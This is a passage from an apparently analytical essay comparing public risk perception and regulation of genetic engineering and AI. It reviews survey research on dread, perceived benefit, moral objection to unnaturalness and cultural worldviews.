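Most of these harms are gradual, and people have already seen examples of them, so they should score fairly low on both factors. This is the best evidence for the dread view. Loss of control is one exception. Eileen Yam, who directs science and society research at Pew, discussed another with the interviewer Robert Wiblin. Some Americans fear that children who hand their thinking to AI will never develop curiosity or critical thinking. That harm would take years to become visible, as is typical of hazards that score high on unfamiliarity.

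A ranking of worries is also an imperfect measure of dread. Someone can put disinformation first because it is happening now and still dread extinction far more. In Germany, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) found that the public rated the statements "AI will destroy humanity" and "AI can no longer be controlled by humans" as more likely than AI experts did. The British poll and the researcher survey also predate the 2026 models whose hacking skills alarmed governments.

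### What extinction warnings do

If people feel little dread about AI only because they have not thought about the worst outcomes, describing those outcomes should change their minds. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, published three online experiments on this question in 2025. The experiments were preregistered and had 10,800 participants, according to the abstract reproduced by Neuroscience News. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a threat to humanity, others about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, and others about benefits.

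In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes and Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present problems such as biased decisions and lost jobs, and found that it does not. Headlines about catastrophe made participants in Britain and the United States more afraid of catastrophe, but they remained much more worried about the present problems.

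The experiments partly support the dread view, since vivid warnings raised fear of catastrophe without making it people's main concern. But they also show that people can come to dread AI. Participants became more afraid after reading a few headlines, and an actual disaster would presumably have a larger effect. Moreover, the experiments measured concern, and people can be concerned about a technology without wanting the government to require approval for it.

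*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a smaller study at Harvard. Its 89 participants estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe before and after an event about the subject, and the average rose by 6 percentage points. Most did not change their answer, but of the 35 who did, 29 raised it. The increase was larger among people who had known little about the subject. For the 15 who said they knew "a little", the average rose by 12 points.

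The answers from before the event are a better test of whether familiarity calms people. If it did, those who knew the subject best should have started with lower estimates, but they did not. However, they were familiar with arguments about extinction, which is different from being familiar with using a chatbot. The participants had also chosen to attend, and there was no comparison group. In a Pew survey that O'Donovan and colleagues cite, experts, who presumably find AI more familiar than anyone, want more regulation, as the public does.

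### Averages and individuals

Lennart Sjöberg, a Swedish psychologist, objected to the psychometric paradigm on statistical grounds. Its strong correlations between dread and perceived risk came from group averages. When he analysed individual answers, qualities such as dread and unfamiliarity explained only about a fifth of the variation in perceived risk. He argued that researchers had left out important influences, including a sense that a technology tampers with nature.

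Averaging can inflate a correlation. In an invented example, four people rate three hazards from 1 to 7, first for dread and then for risk.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycles | 1, 3 | 5, 3 | 3, 1 | 3, 5 | 3, 3 |
| Pesticides | 4, 6 | 4, 2 | 6, 4 | 2, 4 | 4, 4 |
| Nuclear power | 5, 3 | 3, 5 | 5, 7 | 7, 5 | 5, 5 |

Average dread and average risk both rise from 3 to 5, so the correlation between them is 1. For the 12 separate pairs of answers, the squared differences from the overall average of 4 add up to 32 for dread and 32 for risk, while the products of the paired differences add up to only 8. The correlation is 8 ÷ √(32 × 32), or 0.25, so dread accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in risk ratings. Person 2, for example, dreads bicycles more than nuclear power but rates nuclear power as riskier. Averaging hides this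 weak relationship because individual differences in opposite directions cancel out.

The case for Slovic's side of the dispute is that his method suited his question. He and his colleagues wanted to know why people fear some hazards more than others, so the hazard was the right unit of analysis, and averaging across people helped by removing individual differences. Explaining why one person fears a power station and a neighbour does not would require different data.

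I think Slovic and Sjöberg are each right about their own question, but a comparison of regulation across technologies is closer to Slovic's, because a law applies to everyone and politicians pay attention to what large groups of voters want. Sjöberg's objection still limits what one can infer, since a strong correlation across 30 averages does not show that someone who came to dread AI less would want less regulation of it. People may also call a technology dreadful because they already think it risky, in which case their dread is partly the same fear it is supposed to explain.

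### Missing benefits

Some researchers in the same tradition think that people resisted GM food mainly because they saw no benefit to themselves, and that the emphasis on risk is misplaced. The 1978 study had already pointed in this direction. Its participants saw little connection between how risky an activity was and how beneficial it was, but they said they would accept more risk from activities they considered beneficial.

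George Gaskell, a social psychologist in London, and his colleagues developed the argument in 2004. Governments and companies had assumed that Europeans rejected GM food because they overestimated its dangers, and had concluded that scientists should explain the risks better. Interviews led Gaskell and his colleagues to suspect that many people never considered the risks. They tested this idea using answers to a Eurobarometer, one of the EU's regular opinion surveys, which had asked whether applications of biotechnology were useful, whether they were risky and whether governments should encourage them.

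Some people saw both risks and benefits in GM food and seemed to weigh one against the other. Others seemed to follow what psychologists call a lexicographic rule, considering the most important feature first and looking at the next only if the first did not settle the matter. For these people the most important feature was benefit, so they rejected GM food if it offered them none, and hearing that it was safe would not have changed their minds.

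Shoppers had little reason to want the early genetically modified crops. A herbicide-tolerant soya bean saves a farmer time and money, but the oil tastes the same and costs the shopper about as much. Even a small suspicion of risk is enough to make shoppers reject a product with no apparent advantage.

#### GM medicine and GM food

Patients have accepted genetic engineering in medicine for more than forty years. Companies once extracted insulin from the pancreases of pigs and cattle, but engineered bacteria now make it. Europeans who told pollsters they disliked GM food generally supported using the same technique to make medicines, and no sizeable movement has campaigned against GM insulin.

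The contrast counts against the simple claim that people fear genetic engineering because it is unfamiliar. Few people with diabetes could explain how a bacterium makes insulin, and most would find the process as strange as gene transfer in maize, but they know what would happen to them without insulin.

But the dread view can explain the same case. A patient accepts insulin knowingly, a doctor supervises the dose, and the bacteria stay in a steel tank, so the treatment should score low on dread as well as high on benefit. The insulin case alone cannot show which explanation is better, because insulin differs from GM maize in both dread and benefit.

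Tomato paste separates these explanations a little better. In 1996 two British supermarket chains began selling paste made from GM tomatoes, labelled as genetically modified and priced below the ordinary kind. It sold well for at least two years. The engineering was as unfamiliar as in any other GM food, but shoppers could see a benefit in the lower price. Sales then fell as the British controversy over GM food grew, and the shops withdrew the paste in 1999. The early sales support Gaskell and colleagues, but the later collapse does not, because the paste still cost less when people stopped buying it.

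#### Risks and benefits in judgements of AI

*Charting the AI perception gap*, by Brauner and colleagues, provides the most detailed comparison of risk and benefit for AI. *AI & Society* published it in April 2026, following an August 2025 preprint that sets out the method and results. The researchers wrote 71 short scenarios of what AI might do or cause within ten years, such as "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat". Each participant rated a random 15 of them on six-point scales for likelihood, personal risk, benefit and overall value. The preprint's abstract reports 1,110 participants from the German public, but the researchers recruited 1,354 and excluded 254, which leaves 1,100. They compared the public's ratings with those of 119 academic experts on AI, most of them working in Germany.

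The table converts the averages to a scale from −100 to +100, where zero is the midpoint.

| | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | +12.7 | +25.2 |
| Risk | +34.7 | +19.3 |
| Benefit | −5.2 | +15.3 |
| Overall value | −19.7 | −4.0 |

Brauner and colleagues then used regression to estimate how much each person's ratings of risk and benefit contributed to that person's overall verdict. For the public, on the same scale, the result was roughly:

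overall value = −3.6 − 0.36 × risk + 0.70 × benefit

A one-point rise in perceived risk lowered the verdict about half as much as a one-point rise in perceived benefit raised it. For experts, the weights were 0.20 for risk and 0.62 for benefit, so risk counted about a third as much.

Measured from the midpoint of the scales, Germans judged the scenarios negatively mainly because they thought them risky. Benefit had the larger weight, which taken alone would favour the benefit explanation, but risk had a much higher average. Multiplying the public's averages by the weights gives −12.5 points from risk and −3.7 from benefit.

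Comparing the public with the experts gives a different answer. The equation implies that the public's verdict would rise by about 14 points if it saw as much benefit in the scenarios as the experts did, but by less than 6 points if it saw as little risk. The difference in perceived benefit therefore accounts for more of the gap between the two groups' verdicts than the difference in perceived risk. A company trying to win people over would do better to offer a useful product than to reassure them about safety. Gaskell and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about GM food.

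Neither calculation establishes causation. Among the German public, people who saw more risk saw less benefit, with a correlation of −0.64. Slovic and others had found the same pattern for many technologies, and one explanation is that people start from a general liking or dislike and answer the questions about risk and benefit to match. The questions about benefit and overall value were also very similar, and their answers had a correlation of 0.87, so benefit predicts value partly because people give similar answers to similar questions. The scenarios concerned only AI, so the weights might be different for GM food.

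#### Did AI offer more to its users?

The benefit view can explain the contrast in regulation only if people saw more benefit in AI than in GM food, and polls give little support for this. The German public rated the benefits of the AI scenarios slightly below the midpoint. In the 2023 British poll, 36 per cent of people did not think AI could have a positive effect on people's lives, compared with less than 1 per cent of the researchers whom O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed. Pew found that 23 per cent of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 73 per cent of experts. If a lack of perceived benefits were enough to bring about precautionary regulation, AI should have had more of it.

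People's behavior may be better evidence than their answers to pollsters. Many of ChatGPT's users presumably find it useful, for instance when writing an essay, even if they expect AI to be bad for society. European shoppers had no comparable experience with GM crops. The benefits went mostly to farmers, largely on other continents, so shoppers lost little under the moratorium.

This version of the argument is more persuasive than the one based on opinion polls, but it does not work for embryo editing. Britain allowed mitochondrial donation, where Parliament could see which families would benefit. But the Oviedo Convention's ban makes no exception even for fatal diseases, so the governments that agreed to it were not waiting for a larger benefit.

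## The view that biotechnology offends a sense of the natural

The Oviedo Convention's ban on embryo editing makes no exception for treatments that prove safe, which suggests that its drafters objected to the act itself and not only to its dangers. Many people seem to feel the same way about genetic engineering in general. In their view, altering the genes of a living thing violates limits set by nature or by God, even if it is safe. Software doesn't violate those limits, because people don't think of computer programs as natural. If this explanation is right, people wanted to ban biotechnology but only wanted AI to work properly.

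People who hold this view state it fairly bluntly. Farmers castrate male pigs to prevent boar taint, an unpleasant smell in the meat, and gene editing could make castration unnecessary. In *Is gene editing an acceptable alternative to castration in pigs?*, 38 per cent of the opposition to this idea involved an objection to genetic modification of any kind, usually a moral one. One participant found it "outrageous to change the genetic make-up of a living being" for the sake of the market. Others said that nobody knew all the consequences, an objection that more research could answer. In Medical Xpress (2018), Sydney Scott, a marketing professor who studies attitudes to GM food, summed up the moral objection as "it's not OK to poke into the DNA".

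Some philosophers have defended this reaction. Leon Kass, an American bioethicist, argued in 1997 that people's repugnance at human cloning might express a wisdom they could not fully put into words. Michael Sandel argued in 2007 that parents who design a child stop accepting the child as a gift, which would be a loss even if the editing were perfectly safe. Critics reply that repugnance is a poor guide, since many white Americans once felt it at interracial marriage, and that farmers have altered crops for thousands of years. These are good objections to the moral argument, but to explain the law, it is enough that many people feel this way, whether or not they are right.

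### Why the history of a food matters

In 2005 Paul Rozin, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, published a study of what people mean by "natural". Participants rated how natural various things were before and after being frozen, mixed, domesticated or genetically modified, or having an ingredient added or removed. Inserting a gene from another species lowered the ratings most. Domestication lowered them much less, although turning a wild grass into maize changed far more genes than adding one does. Rozin concluded that how a thing has been processed affects how natural people think it is more than what it contains does. On this account, people consider spring water less natural if a factory removes its minerals and then puts the same ones back.

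Rozin and colleagues found in 2004 that most people who preferred natural food still preferred it when told that the artificial version was just as healthy, and a majority did so even when told that the two were chemically identical. Chemically identical foods are equally safe, so no safety test could have changed these people's minds. The preference was weaker for medicines, which fits patients' acceptance of GM insulin.

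People also tend to think that the slightest contact with something unnatural spoils a natural food. IFT's *Research confronts consumer attitudes toward genetically engineered foods* calls this "the magical law of contagion". A toxicologist, by contrast, would ask how much of the substance was present. Campaigners against GM food did not have to create these attitudes. Europe and the United States already had a pro-natural climate before the food arrived, as Scott, Inbar and colleagues point out in *An overview of attitudes toward genetically engineered food*. Still, preferring natural food is different from wanting to ban the alternative.

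Sjöberg, Slovic's critic, added questions about whether a technology interfered with nature or was immoral. The answers formed a separate factor, "tampering with nature", which explained some of the variation in perceived risk that dread and unfamiliarity did not. Sjöberg took this to mean that people consider a technology risky partly because they think it tampers with nature. As with dread, though, people may call a technology unnatural because they already fear it.

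### Traces of the intuition in law

European law on GM crops depends heavily on how a product was made. It defines a GMO by the technique used, and it requires a label even on refined oil from a GM crop that contains no altered DNA. The 2026 regulation on gene-edited plants also fits Rozin's results, because it keeps the old rules for plants with genes from unrelated species. Jauernig, Uhl and Waldhof (2023), in *Genetically Engineered Foods and Moral Absolutism*, argue that Europeans have come to treat banning or approving the technique as a goal in itself, when it should be a means to better food and farming.

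Some legal texts explicitly address concerns beyond safety. Since 1992 the Swiss constitution has required legislators to respect the dignity of living things when they regulate gene technology. In 1982 the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly recommended recognising a right to inherit genes that nobody had artificially changed. It left room for medical treatment, which the later Oviedo Convention did not.

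Poland tried to defend a ban on GM seed in similar terms. Its government told the EU's Court of Justice that manipulating organisms created by God was contrary to the Christian conception of life. In July 2009 the court ruled against Poland because the government had not shown that upholding this belief was the law's real purpose.

The same doubt applies to other laws, since a law can match a moral intuition without resulting from it. European legislators exempted plants mutated by radiation from the rules on genetically modified organisms, though few shoppers would consider such plants natural. California's law on frontier AI also depends on how a product is made, in this case on the computing power used in training, and hardly anyone thinks that a large computation violates nature.

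### Opponents whom no benefit would persuade

Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016), in *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food in the United States*, tried to count the people who wanted a ban whatever the evidence. In June and July 2013 they surveyed 1,022 Americans who matched the population in age, gender and income, and they kept the 859 who passed two attention checks. Participants agreed or disagreed with four statements about genetically engineering plants and animals. In paraphrase, these were:

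1. I do not oppose this.
2. Governments should prohibit it, however great the benefits and however small the risks.
3. Allowing a little of it is as wrong as allowing twice as much.
4. It would be wrong even in a country where everybody approved of it.

Scott and colleagues counted participants as absolute opponents if they opposed genetic engineering and wanted it prohibited regardless of its benefits and risks. Later papers call this position consequence-insensitive opposition. After excluding 56 people who gave contradictory answers, 803 participants remained. Of these, 515 (64 per cent) were opponents, and 366 were absolute opponents, which is 71 per cent of the opponents and 46 per cent of the 803.

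The statements come from research on protected values, which people say they will not trade for anything, especially money. Many people, for example, refuse to consider a market in human organs even if it would save lives. *Climate solution or corporate co-optation?* describes related "taboo trade-offs", in which people refuse to choose because they find the question repugnant. If people see GM food this way, a company that offers cheaper or more nutritious crops in return for a small risk may only offend them.

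*Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food* (Inbar, Scott and Rozin, 2025) reported similar surveys of 1,599 people in France, Germany and the United States. The team's earlier talk, *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral* (2019), gave the shares for whole populations. The two sets of percentages agree so closely that they probably come from the same surveys.

| | France | Germany | United States |
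|---|---|---|---|
| Do not oppose genetic engineering | 9% | 17% | 35% |
| Oppose it, but not regardless of consequences | 6% | 10% | 12% |
| Want it prohibited regardless of consequences | 85% | 73% | 53% |
| Consequence-insensitive share of opponents | 93.1% | 87.4% | 81.3% |

The order of the countries fits the view, since France and Germany have restricted GM crops far more than the United States has. French people also resist products with an obvious benefit. *Japanese Consumer Perceptions of Genetically Modified Food* found that rice engineered to relieve hay fever met more resistance in France than in Japan, Britain or the United States.

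American opinion is harder to reconcile with this view. More than half of Americans wanted genetic engineering prohibited whatever its benefits, yet the United States grows more GM crops than any other country. Inbar and colleagues also found that people who opposed it whatever the consequences favoured stricter policies than other opponents did and were more willing to take part in activism, which makes the lenient American rules more surprising still. Researchers also disagree about whether Europeans have the stronger moral objections. *Public Acceptance of Plant Biotechnology and GM Crops*, a review, reports that moral concerns about GM food appear to be higher in North America and Asia than in Europe.

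#### Do people mean it?

People may agree with an absolute statement without meaning it literally. Jauernig and colleagues put similar statements to 636 Germans, 76 per cent of whom opposed GM crops for food. They gave supporters reversed versions, such as that GM crops should be allowed however great the risks and however small the benefits. On average, opponents agreed with 2.29 of the three statements and supporters with 1.42. Few supporters can have wanted farmers to grow a crop that poisons people, so many participants probably used the statements to express a strong general attitude. Opponents were still clearly more absolute than supporters who held their views equally strongly.

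Most of the German opponents weighed consequences in other matters. Two-thirds of them thought it acceptable to divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five, compared with 79 per cent of supporters. Religion was also slightly less important to opponents than to supporters, so a fear of playing God is unlikely to explain most German opposition.

Some absolute opponents can be persuaded. In the experiment described in the 2019 talk, 31 per cent of them changed their minds after a counter-argument aimed at their moral objection, compared with 9 to 18 per cent in the other three conditions. In a pilot study of 355 online workers, Scott and colleagues had some participants read ten arguments for GM food, including that it could prevent blindness and hunger, before responding to the four statements. Of the participants who read the arguments first, 29 per cent were absolute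 opponents, compared with 35 per cent of those who responded to the statements first. The difference was not statistically significant, but the study was small. If the groups were equal in size, the results are compatible with anything from a fall in absolute opposition of about 16 points to a rise of about 4.

Many people accept even embryo editing for some purposes, although it should be the clearest case of a moral line. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, 72 per cent of Americans said it was appropriate to change an unborn baby's genes to treat a serious disease, but only 19 per cent said the same about making the baby more intelligent. Most of them were judging the purpose of the editing, whereas a ban on all heritable editing applies regardless of purpose.

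### Disgust or fear

Scott and colleagues thought disgust helped explain absolute opposition. Their participants imagined people eating GM tomatoes, apples, tuna and milk, and rated their own disgust from 1 to 9. Absolute opponents averaged 5.48, other opponents 4.42 and supporters 2.62. Participants also judged a fishing practice that kills dolphins, and in that case anger distinguished absolute opponents from the rest better than disgust did. Disgust therefore seemed connected with GM food in particular.

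But disgust was a weak predictor of the laws participants wanted. When Scott and colleagues used regression to predict support for five legal restrictions, such as a ban on all sales, perceived risk had a standardised weight of 0.55 and disgust had a weight of 0.12. They argued that people may think GM food risky because it disgusts them, and in a model that allowed for this, the total effect of disgust rose to 0.34. That model assumes that disgust comes first, which a single survey cannot establish. Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein argued in a 2016 commentary that harm predicted moral judgement thirty times better than disgust, and Inbar, Scott and Rozin published a response defending their work.

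Royzman, Cusimano and Leeman (2017), in *What lies beneath?*, questioned whether the participants had felt disgust at all, because people use the word for almost anything they dislike. They tested this on 130 students in three surveys, each three weeks apart:

1. Half of the students rated how disgusting they found seven unpleasant events, such as stepping in dog mess or shaking a sweaty hand. The other half rated specific reactions to the same events, including nausea, gagging, feeling creeped out and wanting to run away.
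2. The two halves swapped questionnaires.
3. All the students said how far they agreed with absolute restrictions on GM food, nuclear power and stem cell research. The survey appeared to be unrelated to the earlier ones.

Students who had called the events more disgusting were more opposed to GM food, with a correlation of 0.25, much as Scott and colleagues had found. But opposition had a correlation of only 0.03 with the physical signs of disgust (nausea, gagging and loss of appetite), compared with 0.25 for feeling creeped out. A follow-up survey of 42 students confirmed that they used "creeped out" to mean unease about a possible threat. Royzman and colleagues concluded that the earlier research had mistaken fear for disgust.

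A correlation of 0.25 is weak, so fear does not explain much either. The students' scores on a questionnaire about moral purity correlated more strongly, at 0.35, and one of its questions is whether they would call an act wrong because it is unnatural. The study therefore weakens the claim about disgust more than the claim about naturalness. Inbar, Scott and Rozin do not appear to have published a reply. In their 2025 study they looked for other signs of moral conviction, and *Repugnance and consequence-insensitivity (in connection to opposition to genetically-engineered food)* (2025) quotes two new statements about whether putting a price on GM food is offensive or wrong.

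Royzman and colleagues also found that students who wanted absolute restrictions on GM food tended to want them on nuclear power too. This result is a bigger problem for the view, because a reactor does not alter genes, and people can evidently oppose a machine just as absolutely.

### Moral objection to AI

Victória Oldemburgo de Mello, Michael Inzlicht and colleagues, including Inbar, applied the same approach to AI in *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper that now includes four studies. They first measured moral language in 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024, and found about as much in coverage of AI as in that of GMOs and vaccines. Moral language increased after the launches of ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E. But headlines are indirect evidence of public opinion, and a journalist reporting on a biased algorithm may use moral language without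 opposing AI.

The researchers then surveyed representative samples of Americans about uses of AI. Depending on the use, between 6 and 44 per cent were opposed, and most opponents said their position did not depend on the risks or benefits. An earlier version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* covered four uses and found this pattern for art, companionship and legal work, but not for the fourth. People who objected morally to one use tended to object to the others, and they usually gave practical reasons. De Mello and colleagues infer that the moral feeling comes first and the practical reasons afterwards. That may be true of many opponents, but people with a moral conviction can also have sound practical reasons for it.

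For the last study, the researchers invited participants back 75 or 573 days later to do a task in which using AI would benefit them. People whose earlier moral objection was one standard deviation above average used AI 42 per cent less than people with average scores. Some may have avoided AI because they distrusted its answers, but they still gave up a benefit, which is better evidence of conviction than a survey answer alone. By contrast, many Americans who oppose GM food probably eat it regularly, perhaps without knowing.

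These results refute the simplest version of the view, in which genetic engineering offends people morally and software does not. A weaker version, in which biotechnology offends more people, could still be true. In the three-country surveys, 53 per cent of Americans opposed genetic engineering regardless of its consequences, while opposition of any kind never exceeded 44 per cent for any use of AI. But the GM food surveys covered the genetic engineering of plants and animals in general, while the AI surveys covered one use at a time. Separate questions about GM salmon and GM insulin would probably have produced a wide range of answers too.

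#### What seems unnatural about AI

Some uses of AI strike people as unnatural. Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, asked 589 Americans about 100 uses. Each participant saw 12 of them, marked whether each was risky, beneficial, dishonest, unnatural or likely to reduce accountability, and rated its acceptability from 1 to 7. Ninety-seven per cent called a romantic relationship with a robot unnatural, 87 per cent said the same of making a pet more intelligent by merging it with AI, and 75 per cent said it of having a robot deliver a baby.

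For personal uses, such as relationships and health, the average acceptability was roughly:

acceptability = 3.90 − 1.04R + 2.72B − 1.16D − 1.59U − 0.11A

Each letter in the equation is the share of participants who ticked a given quality. For a romance with a robot, the shares were 0.42 for risky (R), 0.11 for beneficial (B), 0.26 for dishonest (D), 0.97 for unnatural (U) and 0.12 for reducing accountability (A). With these shares, the equation predicts a score of 1.91, close to the actual average of 1.89. Unnaturalness lowers the prediction by 1.54 points, about twice as much as risk, dishonesty and reduced accountability combined.

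Across all 100 uses, the five qualities predicted 91 per cent of the variation in average acceptability, compared with 70 per cent for risk and benefit alone. Participants ticked the qualities shortly before rating acceptability, so they may have made their answers match. After Eriksson and colleagues adjusted for this, the five qualities still predicted 47 per cent of the variation.

The uses of AI that people found most unnatural involve love, birth, childcare and the body, but the uses they had most experience of were ordinary ones, such as customer service and drafting emails. This gives the view a better explanation of why AI met fewer rules, which is that the products that reached the public did not interfere with the parts of life that people most want to keep natural. People's objections may not protect those parts of life for long, because people with experience of a use were less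 likely to find it unnatural. They may have got used to it, or they may have tried it because it never bothered them. In vitro fertilisation caused widespread moral alarm around the first birth in 1978 but later became an ordinary medical service.

#### Objections with another source

Other moral objections to AI have more to do with what people think is special about human beings. *Fears about Artificial Intelligence across 20 countries and six domains of application* (Dong, Conway and colleagues) found that people feared AI in a job more when they thought it lacked the psychological traits the job required. *Humans Feel Too Special for Machines to Score Their Morals* (Purcell and Bonnefon, 2022) found that people resist having an AI judge their character partly because they overestimate how unusual their own morals are and expect the AI to miss what is unusual about them.

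Objections of this sort could weaken as AI improves. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* reports a meta-analysis of 163 studies, in which people preferred AI to a human when it seemed more capable and the task did not need to be tailored to them. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* describes a working paper in which Simon Friis and James Riley found that Americans supported automating 30 per cent of occupations with the AI available at the time, and 58 per cent if AI outperformed people at lower cost. They objected on principle to automating about 12 per cent of occupations, including clergy and childcare. Most opposition to AI at work therefore depends on how well it performs, unlike the opposition to GM food found in surveys.

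AI art provokes an objection closer to the one Rozin studied. In experiments published in 2023, Horton, White and Iyengar found that people valued the same picture less when they believed AI had made it. As with food, the history of a thing mattered more than its contents, but people preferred food that humans had interfered with less and pictures that a human had made. A general concern with how things are made could therefore produce moral objections to both technologies, so it cannot by itself explain why governments restricted only one of them.

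Campaigns can also create moral objections. *Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes*, by Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues, reports three experiments in which more than 4,700 Americans were tested with messages against technologies such as hiring algorithms. Moral and practical arguments both persuaded people, but moral arguments made them see their attitudes more as matters of right and wrong, while practical arguments made them do so less. Something similar may have happened with GM food. Europe wrote its first law on GMOs in 1990, and Scott, Inbar and Rozin began counting absolute opponents in 2013, after two decades of campaigning. The political fight over GM food may have produced some of the conviction they measured, in which case that part could not have caused the rules that came before the fight.

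## The view that cultural worldviews decide what is feared

Political fights over technology tend to divide people along the same lines. Americans who worry about nuclear waste usually worry about climate change and air pollution too, and people who dismiss one of these dangers usually dismiss the others. In their 1982 book *Risk and Culture*, the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky tried to explain this pattern by arguing that people fear activities that threaten their preferred way of life and overlook the dangers of activities that support it.

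If cultural worldviews decide what people fear, governments restricted biotechnology because it threatened the values of people with political influence, and regulated AI less because it did not.

### Two scales for a worldview

Douglas classified ways of life by how much people depend on one another and by how far rank, sex or age decides what each person may do. In *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, Kahan divides the theory into two claims. The first is that believing an activity is dangerous is useful to a group, because it justifies restricting the activity and blaming the people who engage in it. The second is that people drift towards beliefs that help their own group. Someone who already blames industry for inequality finds it easy to believe that industry also poisons rivers, while someone who admires business finds this harder because accepting it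 would justify controls on business.

Karl Dake, Wildavsky's doctoral student, was the first to try to measure worldviews in surveys. He used separate scales for hierarchy, egalitarianism and individualism, so a person could score high on both hierarchy and egalitarianism. The theory makes no prediction about such a person. Sjöberg, the critic of the psychometric paradigm, noted that Dake had not reported how reliable the scales were.

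Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues replaced them with two scales on which each person has a single position. Participants say how far they agree with about 30 statements, or 12 in the short version.

- **Hierarchy against egalitarianism.** Agreeing that "we have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country" moves a person towards hierarchy.
- **Individualism against communitarianism.** Agreeing that "the government interferes far too much in our everyday lives" moves a person towards individualism.

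Hierarchical individualists tend to play down environmental and technological risks, while egalitarian communitarians tend to take them seriously. In surveys on climate change, guns and abortion, Kahan's team found that worldview scores predicted perceived risk better than education, income or political ideology did.

Douglas herself complained that the statements had an American feel, and Kahan suspects they would work poorly in translation. He thinks researchers should write new statements for each society, since the theory is about disputes within a society. That focus makes the theory hard to use to explain why Europe restricted GM crops and the United States did not.

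### The nanotechnology experiment

By the time researchers survey people about nuclear power, most have already heard which side their friends are on. Kahan's team therefore chose nanotechnology, the engineering of materials on the scale of atoms and molecules, which about 80 per cent of Americans had heard little or nothing about. Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008), in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, describe the experiment, and *Nature Nanotechnology* published it in print in 2009. It ran in December 2006:

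1. The researchers recruited about 1,850 American adults from an online panel, weighted the sample to match the population, and measured everyone's worldview.
2. About 1,500 participants read only a short, neutral definition of nanotechnology.
3. The other 350 or so also read one paragraph on benefits and one on risks, in random order. The benefits included stain-resistant clothing, faster computers and better treatments for disease. The risks included harm to people who breathe in the particles, and invisible devices that could spy on them.
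4. All the participants judged whether the risks or the benefits would be greater, on a four-point scale where a higher score means more benefit.

Because the researchers compared separate groups, no participant could revise an earlier answer in order to seem open-minded.

| Average score | Definition only | With balanced information |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |
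| All participants | 2.66 | 2.65 |

Hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians did not differ significantly when given only the definition. After both groups read the same two paragraphs of information, hierarchical individualists saw more benefit and egalitarian communitarians saw more risk. The overall average stayed almost unchanged.

Kahan's later chapter presents the result more dramatically. It uses a statistical model to estimate that 61 per cent of each group thought the benefits greater than the risks before reading the information, and that 86 per cent of one group and 23 per cent of the other thought so afterwards. The groups' raw averages moved in opposite directions by only 0.16 points each. The team also used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction and so reach statistical significance more easily. The experiment is good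 evidence that worldviews affect how people respond to information about a new technology, but the effect was probably smaller than the percentages suggest.

#### Familiarity, uses and messengers

The experiment also casts doubt on the idea that people stop fearing a technology once they know about it. Among participants who read only the definition, 81 per cent of those already familiar with nanotechnology thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47 per cent of the rest. But the familiar group also worried less about guns, mad cow disease and GM food, which knowing about nanotechnology can't explain. People with individualistic and hierarchical values were more likely both to have heard of nanotechnology and to like it. In Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008), Kahan said that pollsters who credited familiarity had been "confusing cause with effect". The experiment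 did not test whether everyday use of a technology makes people less afraid of it.

The same technology can alarm either individualists or egalitarians, depending on which use they have in mind. Kahan and Rejeski (2009) report in *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* that when researchers emphasised nanotechnology's use in consumer goods, individualists saw more benefit and egalitarians saw more risk. The pattern reversed when researchers emphasised its use in monitoring pollution.

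People also consider who is speaking. Kahan's team asked 1,500 Americans about a vaccine against HPV, a sexually transmitted virus that causes cervical cancer. One group read no arguments, a second read arguments for and against the vaccine, and a third read the same arguments attributed to invented experts with recognisable values. Participants disagreed most when each expert took the side that people with those values would expect, and less when the experts swapped sides.

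### How much do worldviews explain?

Sjöberg mainly objected that cultural theory explained only about 5 to 10 per cent of the variation in perceived risk, less than the psychometric paradigm he also criticised. Kahan replied, in part, that his scales were better than Dake's. In an exchange quoted in the blog post *Prediction vs. Inference* (2013), he defended a regression in which worldviews accounted for 45 per cent of the variance, suggesting half-jokingly that a figure is impressive if it beats the one for Viagra as a predictor of recovery from impotence.

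Even Sjöberg's figures leave room for a political divide. If a single worldview score explains 10 per cent of the variation in worry, the correlation between the two is √0.10, or about 0.32. If worldview and worry scores both follow a bell curve, 60 per cent of the more egalitarian half of the population will then be in the more worried half, compared with 40 per cent of everyone else, which is a large enough gap for politicians to notice. If the worldview score explains 45 per cent, the split is about 73 to 27.

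Both men could be right, since Kahan was defending one regression and worldviews matter far more for some risks than for others. But even if worldviews explained every disagreement about GM food and AI, that would not settle why governments regulated one more strictly than the other.

### From fear to law

The theory needs additional steps to explain law. First, a technology has to threaten a group's values. Its members then come to see the technology as dangerous and want the government to restrict it. Finally, the group needs enough power to pass a law, or at least to block approvals.

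If a technology offends one group and an equally strong group admires it, we should expect deadlock, or rules that change when power changes hands. If it offends both, strict rules should pass with little argument. A poll that shows no division could therefore mean that nobody feels threatened or that everybody does, so we also need to know how many people are opposed.

#### GM food

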